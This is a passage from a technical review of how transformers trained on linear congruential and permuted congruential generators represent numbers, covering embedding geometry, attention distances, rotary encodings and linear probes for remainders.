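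The number of components involved suggests whether the model stores bits or circles. Two bits need only two directions, and parity already occupies the first component, so a pure bit scheme would need one more to separate the four classes of n mod 4. Here the classes spread over two more. Scores on different components are uncorrelated and average zero, so a score that depends only on n mod 4 and is uncorrelated with parity must give 0 and 2 opposite values, and likewise 1 and 3. If the clusters are tight, 0 must therefore lie opposite 2 in the plot, and 1 opposite 3, as on a circle of period 4. This geometry fits parity plus a circle better than one direction per bit. Tao and colleagues describe the embeddings as a binary representation, which is right in the sense that a number's cluster determines its two lowest bits.

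The similarity map is consistent with the projections. Numbers that are 2^k apart have similar embeddings, and the similarity increases with k. Two such numbers share their lowest k bits, so they coincide on every component with a period of 2^k or less. For example, 5 and 7 share one low bit, while 5 and 69 share six. The map does not depend on which components the analyst plotted, so the mod 2 and mod 4 clusters cannot be a minor feature of a few selected directions. Tao and colleagues do not report how much variance the components explain, so the map is the main evidence of how prominent the structure is.

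### LCGs with unseen moduli

A model that must handle new moduli cannot rely on one set of remainders. Tao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences with 128 different moduli, none larger than 2457, and kept 1800, 2048 and 2352 for testing. In the model's embedding matrix, the numbers form a half circle along the first principal component, the second component separates even numbers from odd, and the third groups numbers by remainder mod 3.

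Tao and colleagues suggest that the circle stays open because the model has no fixed modulus at which the numbers would wrap around to 0. That is plausible, but PCA bends many smooth orderings into an arc, so the half circle may show only that nearby numbers have similar embeddings. The splits mod 2 and mod 3 are more specific evidence of periodic structure. Tao and colleagues attribute them to the training data, where 2 and 3 are the most common prime factors of the moduli. About half of all moduli are even and a third are divisible by 3, but only a seventh are divisible by 7.

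Remainders for larger primes appear when the same analysis moves from the embedding matrix to the first layer of attention. The procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a test modulus m and a full-period rule, and run the model on m sequences, one for each starting number.
2. Set the contributions of all first-layer heads except one to zero, and record that head's output.
3. Take the output at the first position of each sequence, which gives one vector per starting number.
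4. Apply PCA to these m vectors and label each point with its number.

For modulus 2352, one head's output groups the numbers by remainder mod 14. A second head groups them mod 4 for modulus 2048, and a third groups them mod 3 for modulus 1800. The outputs of two other heads are related to remainders mod 5. The groups stayed the same when Tao and colleagues changed the multiplier, increment, modulus, starting number and position, although the order of the numbers in the plots varied. Another head, which attends to the largest numbers in the sequence and so helps to estimate the modulus, shows no strong clustering by remainder. Pruning experiments link the specialised heads to the digits the model predicts.

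At the first position, the mask hides all later tokens, so a head can attend only to the first token, with a weight of exactly 1. Its output is then a linear function of the token embedding, apart from the normalisation before attention and a constant for the position. A linear map cannot create clusters mod 14 from embeddings that don't encode them, so the information about remainders mod 7 must already be in the embedding matrix. It must lie in directions with less variance than the first three principal components, so an analysis limited to those components would have missed it.

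### Bit patterns in PCG embeddings

In the LCG models, the remainders were predictable from the generator's arithmetic. Tao and Barkeshli found a less expected pattern in a transformer trained on XSLRR-16/8, a PCG with a 16-bit hidden state and 8-bit outputs. The generator XORs the upper and lower bytes of the state, then rotates the result to the right by 0 to 7 places, moving bits that fall off the right end to the left. The top three bits of the state set the size of the rotation.

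The transformer has one token for each of the 256 outputs. Tao and Barkeshli matched its leading components to properties of the tokens' bits, where b₀ is the lowest bit:

| Component | Share of variance | Matching property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | Number of zero bits |
| 2 | 4.0% | Number of runs of zeros |
| 3 | 3.2% | (b₀ + b₂ + b₄ + b₆) − (b₁ + b₃ + b₅ + b₇) |
| 4 | 2.4% | Approximately (2b₁ + b₂ + 2b₅ + b₆) − (b₀ + 2b₃ + b₄ + 2b₇) |
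| 5 and 6 | Not given | Weak, mixed dependence on several bits |

A run is an unbroken stretch of zeros between 1s, with the two ends of the byte joined. The token 126, or 01111110, therefore has one run, of length two. Tao and Barkeshli report a perfect correlation for each of the first two components.

The second component shows that the model does more than give each bit its own direction. Under that scheme, every component would be a weighted sum of bits. The number of runs depends on whether neighbouring bits are equal. If sᵢ is +1 or −1 according to bit i, the number of runs is

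2 − (s₀s₁ + s₁s₂ + … + s₆s₇ + s₇s₀)/4,

which contains only products of two bits. (The formula gives 0 for the all-zero byte, which has no 1s to bound a run.) In the Walsh basis, the first, third and fourth components are sums of single-bit functions, while the second is a sum of functions of adjacent pairs.

### Eighteen clusters and 36 rotation classes

On a plot of the first two components, the 256 tokens form 18 clusters, one for each possible combination of the number of zeros and the number of runs. A token with z zeros has at least one run and at most z, and it cannot have more runs than 1s because at least one 1 must separate neighbouring runs. The maximum number of runs for z = 1 to 7 is therefore 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. These sum to 16 clusters, and the all-zero and all-one tokens add one each.

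Rotating a token's bits doesn't change its cluster, but the clusters are coarser than the rotation classes. Two bytes belong to the same rotation class if rotating one can produce the other. Among the 256 bytes, 2 have eight identical bits, 2 repeat every two bits, 12 repeat every four bits and no sooner, and the other 240 repeat only after all eight. Dividing each count by the size of its classes gives 2/1 + 2/2 + 12/4 + 240/8 = 36 classes.

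The next table gives the number of rotation classes in each cluster. The all-zero and all-one tokens make up the remaining two clusters and two classes.

| Runs of zeros | 1 zero | 2 zeros | 3 zeros | 4 zeros | 5 zeros | 6 zeros | 7 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | – |
| 3 | – | – | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 | – | – | – |

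The largest cluster holds 36 tokens from five rotation classes. It includes 23 (00010111) and 51 (00110011), which both have four zeros in two runs but are not rotations of each other. It also includes 29 (00011101), a rotation of the mirror image of 23, even though the generator never reverses a byte. The first two components therefore track the number of zeros and the number of runs they form, both of which survive rotation, but do not identify the rotation class. Lower components may or may not separate the classes within a cluster.

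### Why rotated outputs favour these features

A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the embedding can reflect only what the token reveals by itself. Over a full period, the generator's state takes each of its 65,536 values once, so every combination of an unrotated byte and a rotation amount occurs 32 times. If only the output 00010111 is known, each of its eight rotations is therefore equally likely to be the byte before rotation. The individual bits of that byte remain uncertain, and the token determines only the features that rotation preserves, such as the number of zeros and the number of runs, counted circularly.

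*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) gives a more general argument based on symmetry in the data. If a group of transformations permutes a set of words without changing their co-occurrence statistics, the components of the word embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations. The theorems require that the group can carry any word in the set to any other. Rotating a byte never changes its number of zeros, so rotations cannot carry every byte to every other, and the theorems do not apply directly.

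Part of the reasoning still applies. If rotating both tokens by one place leaves their similarity unchanged, each principal component's scores either stay the same, change sign, or belong to a pair of equal variance that the rotation mixes. The number of zeros and the number of runs stay the same, while the third component changes sign because the rotation swaps the even and odd positions.

The fourth component is a wave over the bit positions, with weights −1, 2, 1, −2, −1, 2, 1, −2. If the symmetry were exact, this component would have a partner with the same wave shifted by one position and the same share of the variance. The fifth component is the natural candidate, but Tao and Barkeshli found no clean pattern in it. Either the symmetry is only approximate or the partner is mixed with other features. Symmetry also cannot explain why the features that survive rotation have the most variance,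 because it determines the types of components but not their ranking.

### Training on several generators

Tao and Barkeshli also trained a model on a mixture of four generator types. Two rotate their outputs, one shifts the output window by a variable amount, and one is a truncated LCG, which outputs the top bits of its state unchanged. On the first two principal components of this model's embeddings, the tokens form two broad bands, one even and one odd. Within the bands, the second component orders tokens roughly by their number of 1s in binary.

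The 18 clusters therefore do not appear in every transformer whose tokens are bytes. Rotation does not preserve parity, since rotating 00000001 right by one place turns an odd number into an even one. Parity does matter for a truncated LCG, whose lowest output bit always comes from the same position in the state and has the shortest period of the output bits. The number of 1s is useful for the rotating generators and remains visible in the mixture. This explanation fits the plots, but the mixture changes several things at once, so it cannot establish which generator is responsible for the bands.

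### Persistence at larger moduli

The zero-run clusters also appear when Tao and Barkeshli increase the modulus, which lengthens the outputs. For 9-bit tokens, the two counts allow 22 clusters for 60 rotation classes, so each cluster covers more classes on average than it does for shorter tokens.

The shared structure may explain why a model for a larger modulus trains faster if it starts from the weights of a model trained on a smaller modulus. In one experiment, Tao and Barkeshli took a model trained on modulus 2^16 and continued training it on 2^18. The first 256 tokens started from their old embeddings, and the 256 new tokens started from random ones. The old embeddings moved only slightly, while the new ones gradually lined up with them.

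The rule may explain why the old embeddings needed so little change. Each old token gains a leading zero when written as a 9-bit string. This raises every zero count by one and preserves the order along the first component, including the position of the all-zero token. It changes the number of runs only for the quarter of old tokens that begin and end with a 1.

The evidence from the largest moduli is also weaker, because the models that reached high accuracy at 2^20 and 2^22 started from the weights of models trained on smaller moduli and may have inherited the clusters. These models show that the pattern remains useful enough to survive further training, but they are not independent evidence that training produces it.

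### Variance is a poor guide to importance

The first four components of the PCG embeddings explain 14.7% of the variance, and all four are well above noise. The fourth explains 2.4%, while the top component of random embeddings for 256 tokens in 1,024 dimensions would explain about 0.9%. Tao and Barkeshli suggest that the remaining 85% or so of the variance keeps individual tokens distinct, which the model needs because it has to predict an exact token and not just a cluster. Some of it may also contain structure that no one has labelled.

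A feature that explains little of the variance can still play a large role in the computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLP trained to output two properties of a binary vector, one a linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network computed both perfectly on unseen inputs. In the layer just before the output, the linear property explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%, so plots of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the linear property and almost no sign of the nonlinear one.

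In an earlier study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the hard property was whether the sum of the inputs is odd, which is a kind of remainder. The hard property moved to the fourth component when the network also had to learn two easy properties, and to the fifth or sixth when it had to learn three or four.

Much of the gap in variance comes from the order of learning, because networks tend to learn simple and common features first, and those features end up with more variance. Lampinen and colleagues report that training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. These results come from hidden layers rather than embedding matrices, although the same work found similar biases in transformers. They may explain why remainders mod 2 and 3 dominate the embeddings of the LCG model with unseen moduli, while remainders mod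 7 are harder to find. The model needs all of these remainders, but multiples of 2 and 3 are more common among the training moduli.

### Choosing labels after seeing the plot

An analyst who tries enough labels can make almost any component look meaningful. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) colours projections of number tokens by numerical value, lowest prime factor, parity, number of divisors and Euler's totient (how many smaller numbers share no factor with a given number). Trying several labels is reasonable in exploratory work, but these overlap. Every even number has 2 as its lowest prime factor, and even numbers tend to have more divisors and smaller totients than odd numbers of similar size. A split between even and odd numbers could therefore make four of the five colourings look structured.

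One safeguard is to derive the expected layout before plotting. Storan and colleagues predicted that month names would lie on circles and calculated the radii from word counts in a Wikipedia corpus. They compared the predicted positions with the first four components of the embeddings. The average cosine similarity per month was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

An analyst can also compare rival labels on new data. Storan and colleagues tested their proposed symmetry for musical chords against seven alternatives, using Bach chorales they had left out of the fit. It predicted chord statistics about as well as any of the alternatives, including some with more free parameters. For number tokens, an analyst could fix a labelling rule on one trained model and then measure how well it fits the components of models trained from new random weights.

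## Attention patterns by token distance

Attention weights directly show which earlier numbers a model uses for a prediction, whereas token embeddings can show only how it encodes each number. If the remainders in a sequence repeat at fixed intervals, a model that exploits the repetition should attend to tokens at matching intervals. Researchers therefore sort attention weights by token distance, the number of positions between a query token and the earlier token it attends to.

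### Counting distances

Tao and Barkeshli analysed a transformer trained on PCG sequences roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on test sequences and record every head's attention weights.
2. For each query, keep the k tokens with the largest weights (here k = 8).
3. Record the distance from the query to each of these tokens, and discard distance 0.
4. Pool the distances over all positions and heads in a layer, and plot a histogram.
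5. Look for distances that occur much more often than their neighbours.

At distance 0, a query attends to its own token. Tao and Barkeshli leave this distance out of their histogram because its peak would dominate the scale. Without it, the histogram doesn't show what share of attention goes to earlier tokens.

Ranking also discards the size of the weights, so a token with 90% of the attention counts the same as one with 1%. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, keep the weights instead. For a prompt of N tokens, their score at distance Δ is

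s(Δ) = (1/(N − Δ)) · Σᵢ αᵢ,ᵢ₋Δ, with i running from Δ + 1 to N,

where αᵢ,ⱼ is the weight that the query at position i puts on position j. They average this score over 500 prompts. They also exclude the first four positions, because language models put unusually large weights on the earliest tokens. In a top-k histogram, a head that always attends to the first token adds one count at every distance, since that token is at a different distance from each query.

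Pooling attention across heads and sequences can hide which of them produce a peak. Peaks at distances 64 and 256 may come from one head that uses both or from two heads that use one each. If the test sequences come from several generators, a peak may appear only in sequences from one of them. A head that attends to particular values, such as the largest number so far, may produce no peak even though its attention is sharply focused.

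### Useful distances in an LCG

Applying an LCG's rule r times is equivalent to applying a single LCG step with multiplier aʳ and a new increment. For a full-period sequence with a power-of-two modulus, the best choices of r are powers of two. If r = 2^k, then aʳ − 1 is a multiple of 2^(k+2), and the new increment is 2^k times an odd number. The number r steps later therefore has the same lowest k bits, and the next bit is flipped.

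The higher bits become easier too. Tao and colleagues point out that if a bit has period 2^w in the original sequence, its period is 2^w / gcd(r, 2^w) when only every r-th number is kept, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. With modulus 2048 and r = 32, the lowest five bits stay constant and the top bit's period falls from 2048 steps to 64.

Two earlier numbers at equal spacing provide much more than one. Because every r-step jump uses the same multiplier and increment,

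xₜ = 2xₜ₋ᵣ − xₜ₋₂ᵣ + (aʳ − 1)(xₜ₋ᵣ − xₜ₋₂ᵣ) mod m.

In the last term, the first factor is a multiple of 2^(k+2) and the second is a multiple of 2^k, so the term cannot affect the lowest 2k + 2 bits. A model can get those bits from 2xₜ₋ᵣ − xₜ₋₂ᵣ without knowing a or c. For example, the rule x → 5x + 3 mod 16 produces 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7. With r = 2, the formula gives 2 · 13 − 3 = 23 for the last number, which is 7 mod 16. For modulus 2048, r = 32 is enough to recover all eleven bits.

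### One layer and one head

Tao and colleagues looked for these distances in their one-layer, single-head model for modulus 2048. To predict the number at position t, the model attends most strongly to position t − 2^k, for the largest k that fits in the context, and next most strongly to t − 2^(k−1). Fainter lines in the attention map lie at multiples of smaller powers of two.

The table lists the two main distances, counted back from the predicted number. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that copied the unchanged bits and guessed the rest.

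| Position of predicted number | Strongest | Second strongest | Bits to copy | Accuracy from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–31 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 32–63 | 32 | 16 | 5 | 1.6% |
| 64–127 | 64 | 32 | 6 | 3.1% |
| 128–255 | 128 | 64 | 7 | 6.3% |

Pooling over positions can be misleading, as this model shows. For predictions at positions 1 to 255, a histogram of the two strongest distances would have 192 counts at distance 64 and only 128 at distance 128, even though 128 is the strongest distance for half of the predictions.

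The model's accuracy follows the same schedule, rising in a step each time the position reaches a power of two. When Tao and colleagues converted predictions and answers to binary, they found that the model gets more bits right at each step. The product of the eleven per-bit accuracies matches the overall accuracy, as it should if errors in different bits are independent. The curves for different multipliers and increments coincide, so the timing depends on how far back the model can attend and not on the particular rule. This evidence is valuable because it comes from the predictions and does not require interpreting attention weights.

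The model must do more than copy, since one layer with one head can learn the task and copying alone would keep accuracy below 10% for most of the context. From position 64 onwards, the two strongest distances would be enough in principle, because xₜ = 2xₜ₋₃₂ − xₜ₋₆₄ mod 2048. The trained model does not seem to work this way, since it predicts the higher bits poorly when all but the two most-attended tokens are masked, so it needs the faint lines as well. Formulas with more terms can use closer tokens. For example, 3xₜ₋₈ − 3xₜ₋₁₆ + xₜ₋₂₄ also gives all eleven bits. The faint lines fit a method like this, but the attention map is not enough to identify the formula.

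Measured attention distances differ by one depending on whether the count starts at the query or at the number being predicted. The query sits one position before the number it predicts, so a token 64 places before the prediction is 63 places before the query. Tao and colleagues count from the predicted number in their main text but from the query in a figure caption. The main text's count fits the arithmetic. In the sequence 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, suppose the model has just received 7 and must predict 6, or 0110 in binary. Four places before the 6 is 2 (0010), which has the same two low bits as 6. Four places before the 7 is 3 (0011), which has the same two low bits as 7. An analyst should therefore use histogram bins one position wide and state where the count starts.

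### Distances that change with the modulus

A model that handles unseen moduli needs to attend at different distances for different sequences. Tao and colleagues examined one head beyond the first layer of their four-layer model for this task. For each query, they measured the spacing between the four most-attended tokens, which removes any constant offset from the query.

The head consistently attends to tokens at multiples of 4 positions back when the sequence has modulus 2048, and at multiples of 14 when it has modulus 2352. Both distances suit the arithmetic. A jump of 4 leaves the lowest two bits unchanged with modulus 2048. Since 2352 = 2⁴ · 3 · 7², a jump of 14 leaves the remainders mod 2 and mod 7 unchanged. It also shortens the period of the remainder mod 16 from 16 steps to 8, and of the remainder mod 49 from 49 steps to 7. The remainder mod 3 still takes three jumps to repeat.

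The result for 14 is more striking because only about one spacing in 14 would be a multiple of 14 by chance, compared with one in four for multiples of 4. Tao and colleagues conclude that the head adjusts its distance to the modulus. However, the two sequences also differ in multiplier and increment, with a = 5 and c = 31 for modulus 2048, and a = 85 and c = 5 for modulus 2352. The multiplier could matter, since a − 1 is 4 for the first sequence and 84, a multiple of 14, for the second. A cleaner test would use a = 85 and c = 5 with both moduli, which gives both sequences a full period.

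### Distances in the PCG model

Tao and Barkeshli applied their top-8 procedure to a model trained on a mixture of truncated LCGs and three types of PCG. In the first layer, the histogram has strong peaks at distances 64, 128 and 256. In later layers, attention shifts towards shorter distances. They suggest that the first layer picks up the periodic bits of the hidden state, and that later layers rely on local context once the model has inferred the rule.

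Accuracy again improves in steps at powers of two. Models trained only on XSLRR, one of the PCG types that rotate their output, pass 90% accuracy after about ½√m numbers, for moduli m from 2^14 to 2^22. For m = 2^16, that is 128 numbers, which is also one of the three peak distances in the mixed model.

Unlike the LCG model, the model cannot be copying output bits at these peaks. Even in the truncated LCG, the easiest of the four types, the output is the top eight bits of a 16-bit state. The lowest of these repeats every 512 steps, so no output bit stays constant over a jump of 64, 128 or 256. That lowest bit always flips over a jump of 256, so a model could predict it by reversing its earlier value. In the PCGs, rotation or shifting moves the bits around, and the useful relation must be less direct. Tao and Barkeshli say they have not studied the precise nature of the remaining patterns.

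### A baseline for the histogram

Long distances have a built-in disadvantage in these histograms. Suppose each query picked eight earlier tokens at random. A query with i earlier tokens would pick any given one with probability 8/i, and only queries with at least d earlier tokens could reach distance d. In a context of length L, each head would therefore count distance d about

Σ 8/i ≈ 8·ln(L/d)

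times per sequence, where i runs from d to L − 1 and d is at least 8. For L = 512, the values are:

| Distance | Queries that can reach it | Expected count |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 33.3 |
| 64 | 448 | 16.6 |
| 128 | 384 | 11.1 |
| 256 | 256 | 5.5 |

If the raw peaks at distances 64 and 256 were equally high, the peak at 256 would be three times further above chance. Dividing each observed count by the count expected by chance corrects for this.

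The baseline has no spikes, so it cannot explain why a distance of 64 occurs more often than 63 or 65. It matters more for the claim that later layers prefer short distances. With random choices, half of all recorded distances in a 512-token context would be below about 96. A layer with unfocused attention would therefore also produce a histogram skewed towards short distances, so only an excess of short distances over the baseline counts as a preference.

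Cheng and colleagues' average only partly corrects for the effect of distance. Dividing by N − Δ accounts for the smaller number of queries that can reach a long distance, but those queries also spread their attention over more tokens. Uniform attention would score about ln(N/Δ)/(N − Δ). For N = 512, this is 0.0046 at distance 64 and 0.0027 at distance 256, a ratio of 1.7. In Cheng and colleagues' 6,000-token prompts, uniform attention would score about 0.0004 at distance 1,000. Some heads in the language models they studied have lines at distances above 1,000 with scores around 0.001, only a few times higher.

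### Sequences that repeat

A model can also produce peaks at powers of two by copying, if the sequence repeats within the context. The eventual period of an LCG with a power-of-two modulus is always a power of two, whatever the multiplier and increment. A head that only copied repeated sequences would therefore attend at distances such as 32 and 64 without representing any bits.

The concern is realistic because models learn to copy. Tao and colleagues included short-period sequences in their training data, and their models mastered these early in training, well before they could predict long-period ones. A model trained only on short-period sequences failed to generalise, while one trained only on long-period sequences succeeded.

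Measuring attention on sequences whose period exceeds the context length avoids this problem. The LCG and PCG experiments above meet this condition. The LCG test sequences repeat only after 2048 or 2352 steps. The PCGs' hidden states repeat only after 65,536 steps, and the context holds 512 steps.

### Rotary position encodings

Some position encodings are periodic by construction. Tao and colleagues' LCG models learn a separate vector for each position, but the PCG models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), as do many large language models. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A pair that rotates by θ radians per token adds a term

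A·cos(θd + φ)

to the attention score at distance d, where A and φ depend on the query and key. As *Kairos* (2025) proves for fixed content, this term repeats every 2π/θ tokens. In the standard design, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, a period of about 6.3 tokens, and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

These waves can create peaks that serve no purpose. Du, Huang and colleagues (*WavePrune*, 2026) studied a head in the language model Qwen3-8B that mostly attends to the previous token. Averaged over 100 book excerpts, its attention map also had many fainter lines at longer distances. These "ghost" lines disappeared when they let each pair of coordinates contribute only within its first period. They also proved that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many distances have scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

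Du and colleagues saw a related effect in number sequences. They trained a small transformer on sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous four modulo 1000, so all the useful tokens are nearby. When they doubled the sequence length from 2,048 to 4,096, the standard model kept 76.7% of its attention to nearby tokens, while a model trained with the one-period limit kept 82.8%.

RoPE does not itself favour powers of two. The PCG models have 128 dimensions per head, so with the usual settings each RoPE period is about 15% longer than the one before, and the periods closest to 64, 128 and 256 tokens would be 62.8, 129 and 265. RoPE could still produce a misleading peak at distance 128 if a head learns to attend at distance 64 and one pair of coordinates repeats that peak. But a single pair repeats peaks at even intervals, so there should be another of similar height at 192. A small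 peak at 192 would not be surprising in any case, because that distance also preserves the lowest six bits of an LCG state. If attention at 128 and 256 is clearly higher than at 192, the pattern fits the bit structure better than it fits repetition by RoPE.

The one-period limit would be a poor test for these peaks. A sharp peak at 64 requires a clear difference between 64 and 63, but a wave with a period of 64 tokens is only 0.5% lower at 63 than at its maximum. Fast pairs that have already turned several times must produce that difference, and the limit would remove them along with any ghosts.

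A model can also use a periodic encoding to attend to tokens at a useful distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, prove that for any nonzero query and any chosen distance, some key makes the attention peak at that distance. In Gemma 7B, they found that heads attending to the current or previous token rely on the fastest rotations. Most of the model's queries and keys favour the slowest rotations, which barely change with distance and so suit matching by content. Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, reports the same link between behaviour and frequency across heads in language models that use RoPE. On tasks designed to need only position or only content, limiting the frequencies available to the heads controlled the model's performance.

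Feeding the model random tokens tests whether a head's attention distance depends on content. Cheng and colleagues ran this test on heads that attend at distances from 0 to 4 in three language models. Most kept at least half of their original score, and many scored higher. In these heads, the queries or the keys are nearly the same for every token before rotation, so position determines most of the pattern. For a PCG model, peaks that remained with random tokens would likewise come from position. They could still be useful, because the generator's arithmetic makes a fixed jump of 64 informative.

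### Attention as a function of token value

Token distance doesn't help find structure in modular addition because the input is always "a b =", with a two positions before the equals sign and b one position before it. Nanda and colleagues instead plotted the attention weight from the equals sign to a for every pair of input values. The heat map for the first head is periodic, with frequency k = 35, one of the model's five key frequencies.

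The other three heads also follow a single frequency each: 42, 52 and 42. For every head, the weight on a is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb)), with w = 2πk/113,

where α and β are constants for that head. This formula explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance.

The formula follows from how the attention score is computed. The query always comes from the equals sign, so it is fixed, and the score of a is a constant for its position plus an entry C[a] from a table with one entry per number. The same table is used for b. The equals sign gives itself less than half a percent of the attention, so the attention is effectively split between a and b, and the weight on a is σ(C[a] − C[b]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A single wave explains 92% to 99% of the variance in each head's table, and σ is nearly linear over the range the model uses.

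With k = 35, the table repeats about every 3.2 numbers, so neighbouring numbers can get very different scores while some distant numbers get very similar ones. For example, 0 and 42 get almost the same score because 42 · 35 is 1470, one more than 13 · 113.

The two heads with frequency 42 have nearly opposite waves, so their weights on a add up to about 1 for every input. They also pass on almost the same information from each token. Together they strengthen the signals from a and b without multiplying them, while the heads with frequencies 35 and 52 form products of the two inputs.

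The effects of token distance and token value are harder to separate in an LCG sequence. In a full-period sequence with modulus 2048, two numbers have the same remainder mod 4 exactly when their distance is a multiple of 4. A head that attends by distance and a head that attends to matching remainders would therefore produce the same histogram. Testing on random tokens would distinguish them, since the first head would still attend at the same distances, while the second would attend to matching remainders at any distance.

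In the one-layer model, the task rules out matching by remainder, so the head must find the right token by position. The query depends only on the current number and its position, but beyond parity, the next number's remainder depends on a and c, which the query does not contain. The head that switches from multiples of 4 to multiples of 14 could use either position or remainders, because the first layer of its model already groups numbers by their remainders mod 4 and mod 14.

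## Probes that decode remainders and digits

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of a number, such as its remainder mod 10, from a single vector inside a network. The network stays fixed. Spectra and scatter plots describe all the number embeddings together, but a probe makes a prediction for each number, so it can test whether a remainder is decodable as well as present.

### Linear, circular and nonlinear probes

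The usual linear probe for n mod T is a logistic regression with T classes. Each remainder r has a weight vector w_r and a constant b_r, and the probe's answer for a vector x is the remainder with the highest score

w_r·x + b_r.

The boundaries between the winning regions are flat, so the probe works only if flat cuts can separate the remainders.

Some papers use "linear probe" to mean a regression that computes one number, w·x + b, and rounds it to the nearest integer. This is a much harder test than logistic regression, because the values must lie in order along a single direction. Suppose the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle. The best-fitting regression gives 3.5 for both 0 and 4, 1.9 for both 1 and 3, and 1.3 for 2. Logistic regression gets all ten digits right, because each digit lies further out than the others in its own direction.

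*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) gave the language model Gemma 2 2B sums such as 652 + 185 and tried to read the hundreds digit of its answer from the vector at the equals sign. Predicting the digit by regression worked poorly at every layer, but a circular probe, a small MLP and logistic regression all reached about 92% in the last few layers.

A circular probe looks for one particular layout. In the version that Levy and Geva (2025) used in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, a matrix P with two rows maps each vector to a plane. Training minimises the squared distance between Px and the target point

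(cos(2πr/T), sin(2πr/T)),

and the angle of Px then gives the remainder.

Comparing a circular probe with a logistic one can help distinguish a circular layout from a bitwise one. For n mod 4, logistic regression works perfectly on both layouts, but the circular probe fails on the bitwise layout because it puts 0 opposite 3, while a circle puts 0 opposite 2. The circular probe's best fit maps 0 and 1 to the midpoint of their targets, and 2 and 3 to the midpoint of theirs.

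Nonlinear probes can decode properties that no hyperplane separates, such as parity when numbers lie on a circle of period 4. Fu and colleagues ran a kernel method and an MLP with 64 hidden units alongside their linear probe. But a flexible probe may do some of the calculation itself. For example, it could learn to add two operands encoded in a vector, even if the network has not yet added them.

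### Held-out accuracy

When embeddings have more dimensions than there are numbers to label, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling perfectly, even a random one, so its accuracy on its own training data is not evidence that the embeddings encode remainders or digits. For example, the language models that Fu and colleagues trained have 1,000 number tokens with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. Giving every token a chosen score means solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,024 unknowns, which is possible for any scores if the embeddings are linearly independent.

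A probe's accuracy counts as evidence only when measured on numbers left out of the probe's training. Fu and colleagues split the numbers into ten parts, trained the probe on nine, tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every part had been the test set. They repeated this for models trained from three random seeds and averaged the 30 results.

Even held-out accuracy can mislead if the property changes slowly along the number line. A probe trained on 429 and 431 can predict the hundreds digit of 430 from size alone, when the embedding contains no digit code. It cannot predict the units digit or the remainder mod 7 this way, because consecutive numbers always differ in both.

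### Cohen's kappa

Guessing gives 50% accuracy for parity but only 10% for the remainder mod 10. Cohen's kappa puts the two on the same scale. For T equally common remainders,

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

so 0 is chance and 1, or 100%, is perfect. Fu and colleagues report a kappa of 85.4% at T = 10 for their main transformer. The accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.854 = 0.869, or about 87%.

A probe can score a kappa above zero by decoding only part of the remainder. If it decoded only whether n is even, it would have a 50% chance of guessing n mod 4 correctly, for a kappa of 33%. The same transformer scores 34.9% at T = 4, which Fu and colleagues describe as nontrivial, but parity alone could account for nearly all of it. Likewise, a probe that decoded only n mod 5 would score 44% at T = 10.

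Kappa can also be negative. On the embeddings of GPT-2 XL, the probe for n mod 7 has a kappa of −12.8%, or about 3% accuracy where guessing would give 14%. This is probably because the tokens most similar to n are numbers such as n ± 1, n ± 10 and n ± 100, none of which has the same remainder mod 7 as n. A probe that generalises by similarity would be wrong more often than one that guesses.

### Spread between and within classes

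Whether a linear probe works depends on how far apart the residue classes are and how spread out each class is. Let N be a multiple of T, let μ_r be the average embedding of the N/T numbers with remainder r, and let μ be the average of all N embeddings. The between-class scatter is

S_B = (1/T) Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ,

and the within-class scatter is

S_W = (1/N) Σ_r Σₙ (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ,

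where the inner sum runs over the numbers n with remainder r. The trace of each matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries, written Tr) gives the total spread over all embedding dimensions.

The Fourier spectrum determines both totals. Let Φ_T be the power at the harmonics of period T, which are the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. Fu and colleagues prove that

Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N.

The proof takes the Fourier transform of the T class averages, which gives the original spectrum at the harmonics, multiplied by √(T/N). Because a Fourier transform preserves the sum of squares, Tr(S_B) = Φ_T/N. The power at all other nonzero frequencies, divided by N, is Tr(S_W). A remark elsewhere in the paper misstates the first identity as Φ_T = Tr(S_B)/N. The error shows up in an example with four numbers whose embeddings are 0, 1, 0, 1. The power at frequency 1/2 is Φ_T = 1, and the class averages, 0 and 1,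 have a variance of 1/4, which equals Φ_T/N.

The identity helps explain why the main transformer's kappa is 85.4% at T = 10 but only 63.5% at T = 5 (87% and 71% accuracy), even though n mod 10 determines n mod 5. The harmonics of period 5 are the frequencies 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. A circle of period 10 has its power at 1/10 and 9/10, so it does not separate the averages of the five classes. On that circle, 0 lies opposite 5 and 1 lies opposite 6, and a linear probe for n mod 5 would have to group these opposite points together.

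### Fourier power is necessary but not sufficient

Theorem 1 of Fu and colleagues has two parts:

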